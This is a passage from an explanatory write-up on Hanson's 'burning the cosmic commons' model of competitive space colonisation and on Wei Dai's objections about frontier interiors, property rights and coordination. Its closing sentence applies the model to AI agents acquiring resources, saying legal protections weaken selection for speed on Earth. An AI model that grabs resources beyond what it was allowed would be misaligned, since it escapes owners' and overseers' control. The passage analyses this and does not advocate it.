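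This closely resembles full dissipation. Each colony may grow enormously, but the race uses up the growth, and the number of colonies at the frontier does not rise. However, Hanson gives no dissipation percentage and expects colonists to ignore resources that take too long to exploit, such as most of a star's light or mass. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

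#### Objections to the argument

In a March 1998 email discussion, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between expanding regions and leave their interiors relatively untouched. In a reply titled *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long but accepted that only a model could settle the point. Colonists with other aims might also match the fastest ones at the frontier and use the systems behind it for something else. In his paper, Hanson assumes that those who fall behind keep their ancestors' preference for speed, and he lists changes in preferences as a subject for further work.

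Property rights are another weak point. Dai suggested that colonists in the same area could enforce them. Hanson answered that any such rule would slow the colonists who obeyed it, and that the resources needed to catch someone who had slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with the lead. This makes enforcement very difficult once the race has begun. The objection is weaker against rules that everyone adopts before leaving, particularly if the designers of the first seeds can make the seeds obey them.

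The number of generations also matters. In Hanson's model, colonists make many short hops, so selection can act over many generations. *Space races* argues that long-range colonisation needs few generations and limited resources, so competition within an expanding civilisation might lead to different strategies. It leaves open whether even very aggressive colonists would leave significant resources behind for consumption.

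In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they compete with as little coordination as species do, selection determines how they behave. If they coordinate well, they can choose how much of the frontier to consume. The prediction of a resource share close to 100% therefore applies to a long race for unclaimed resources that nobody can protect. On Earth, owners and courts already protect much of what an AI agent might use, so θ is lower and selection for speed alone is weaker.
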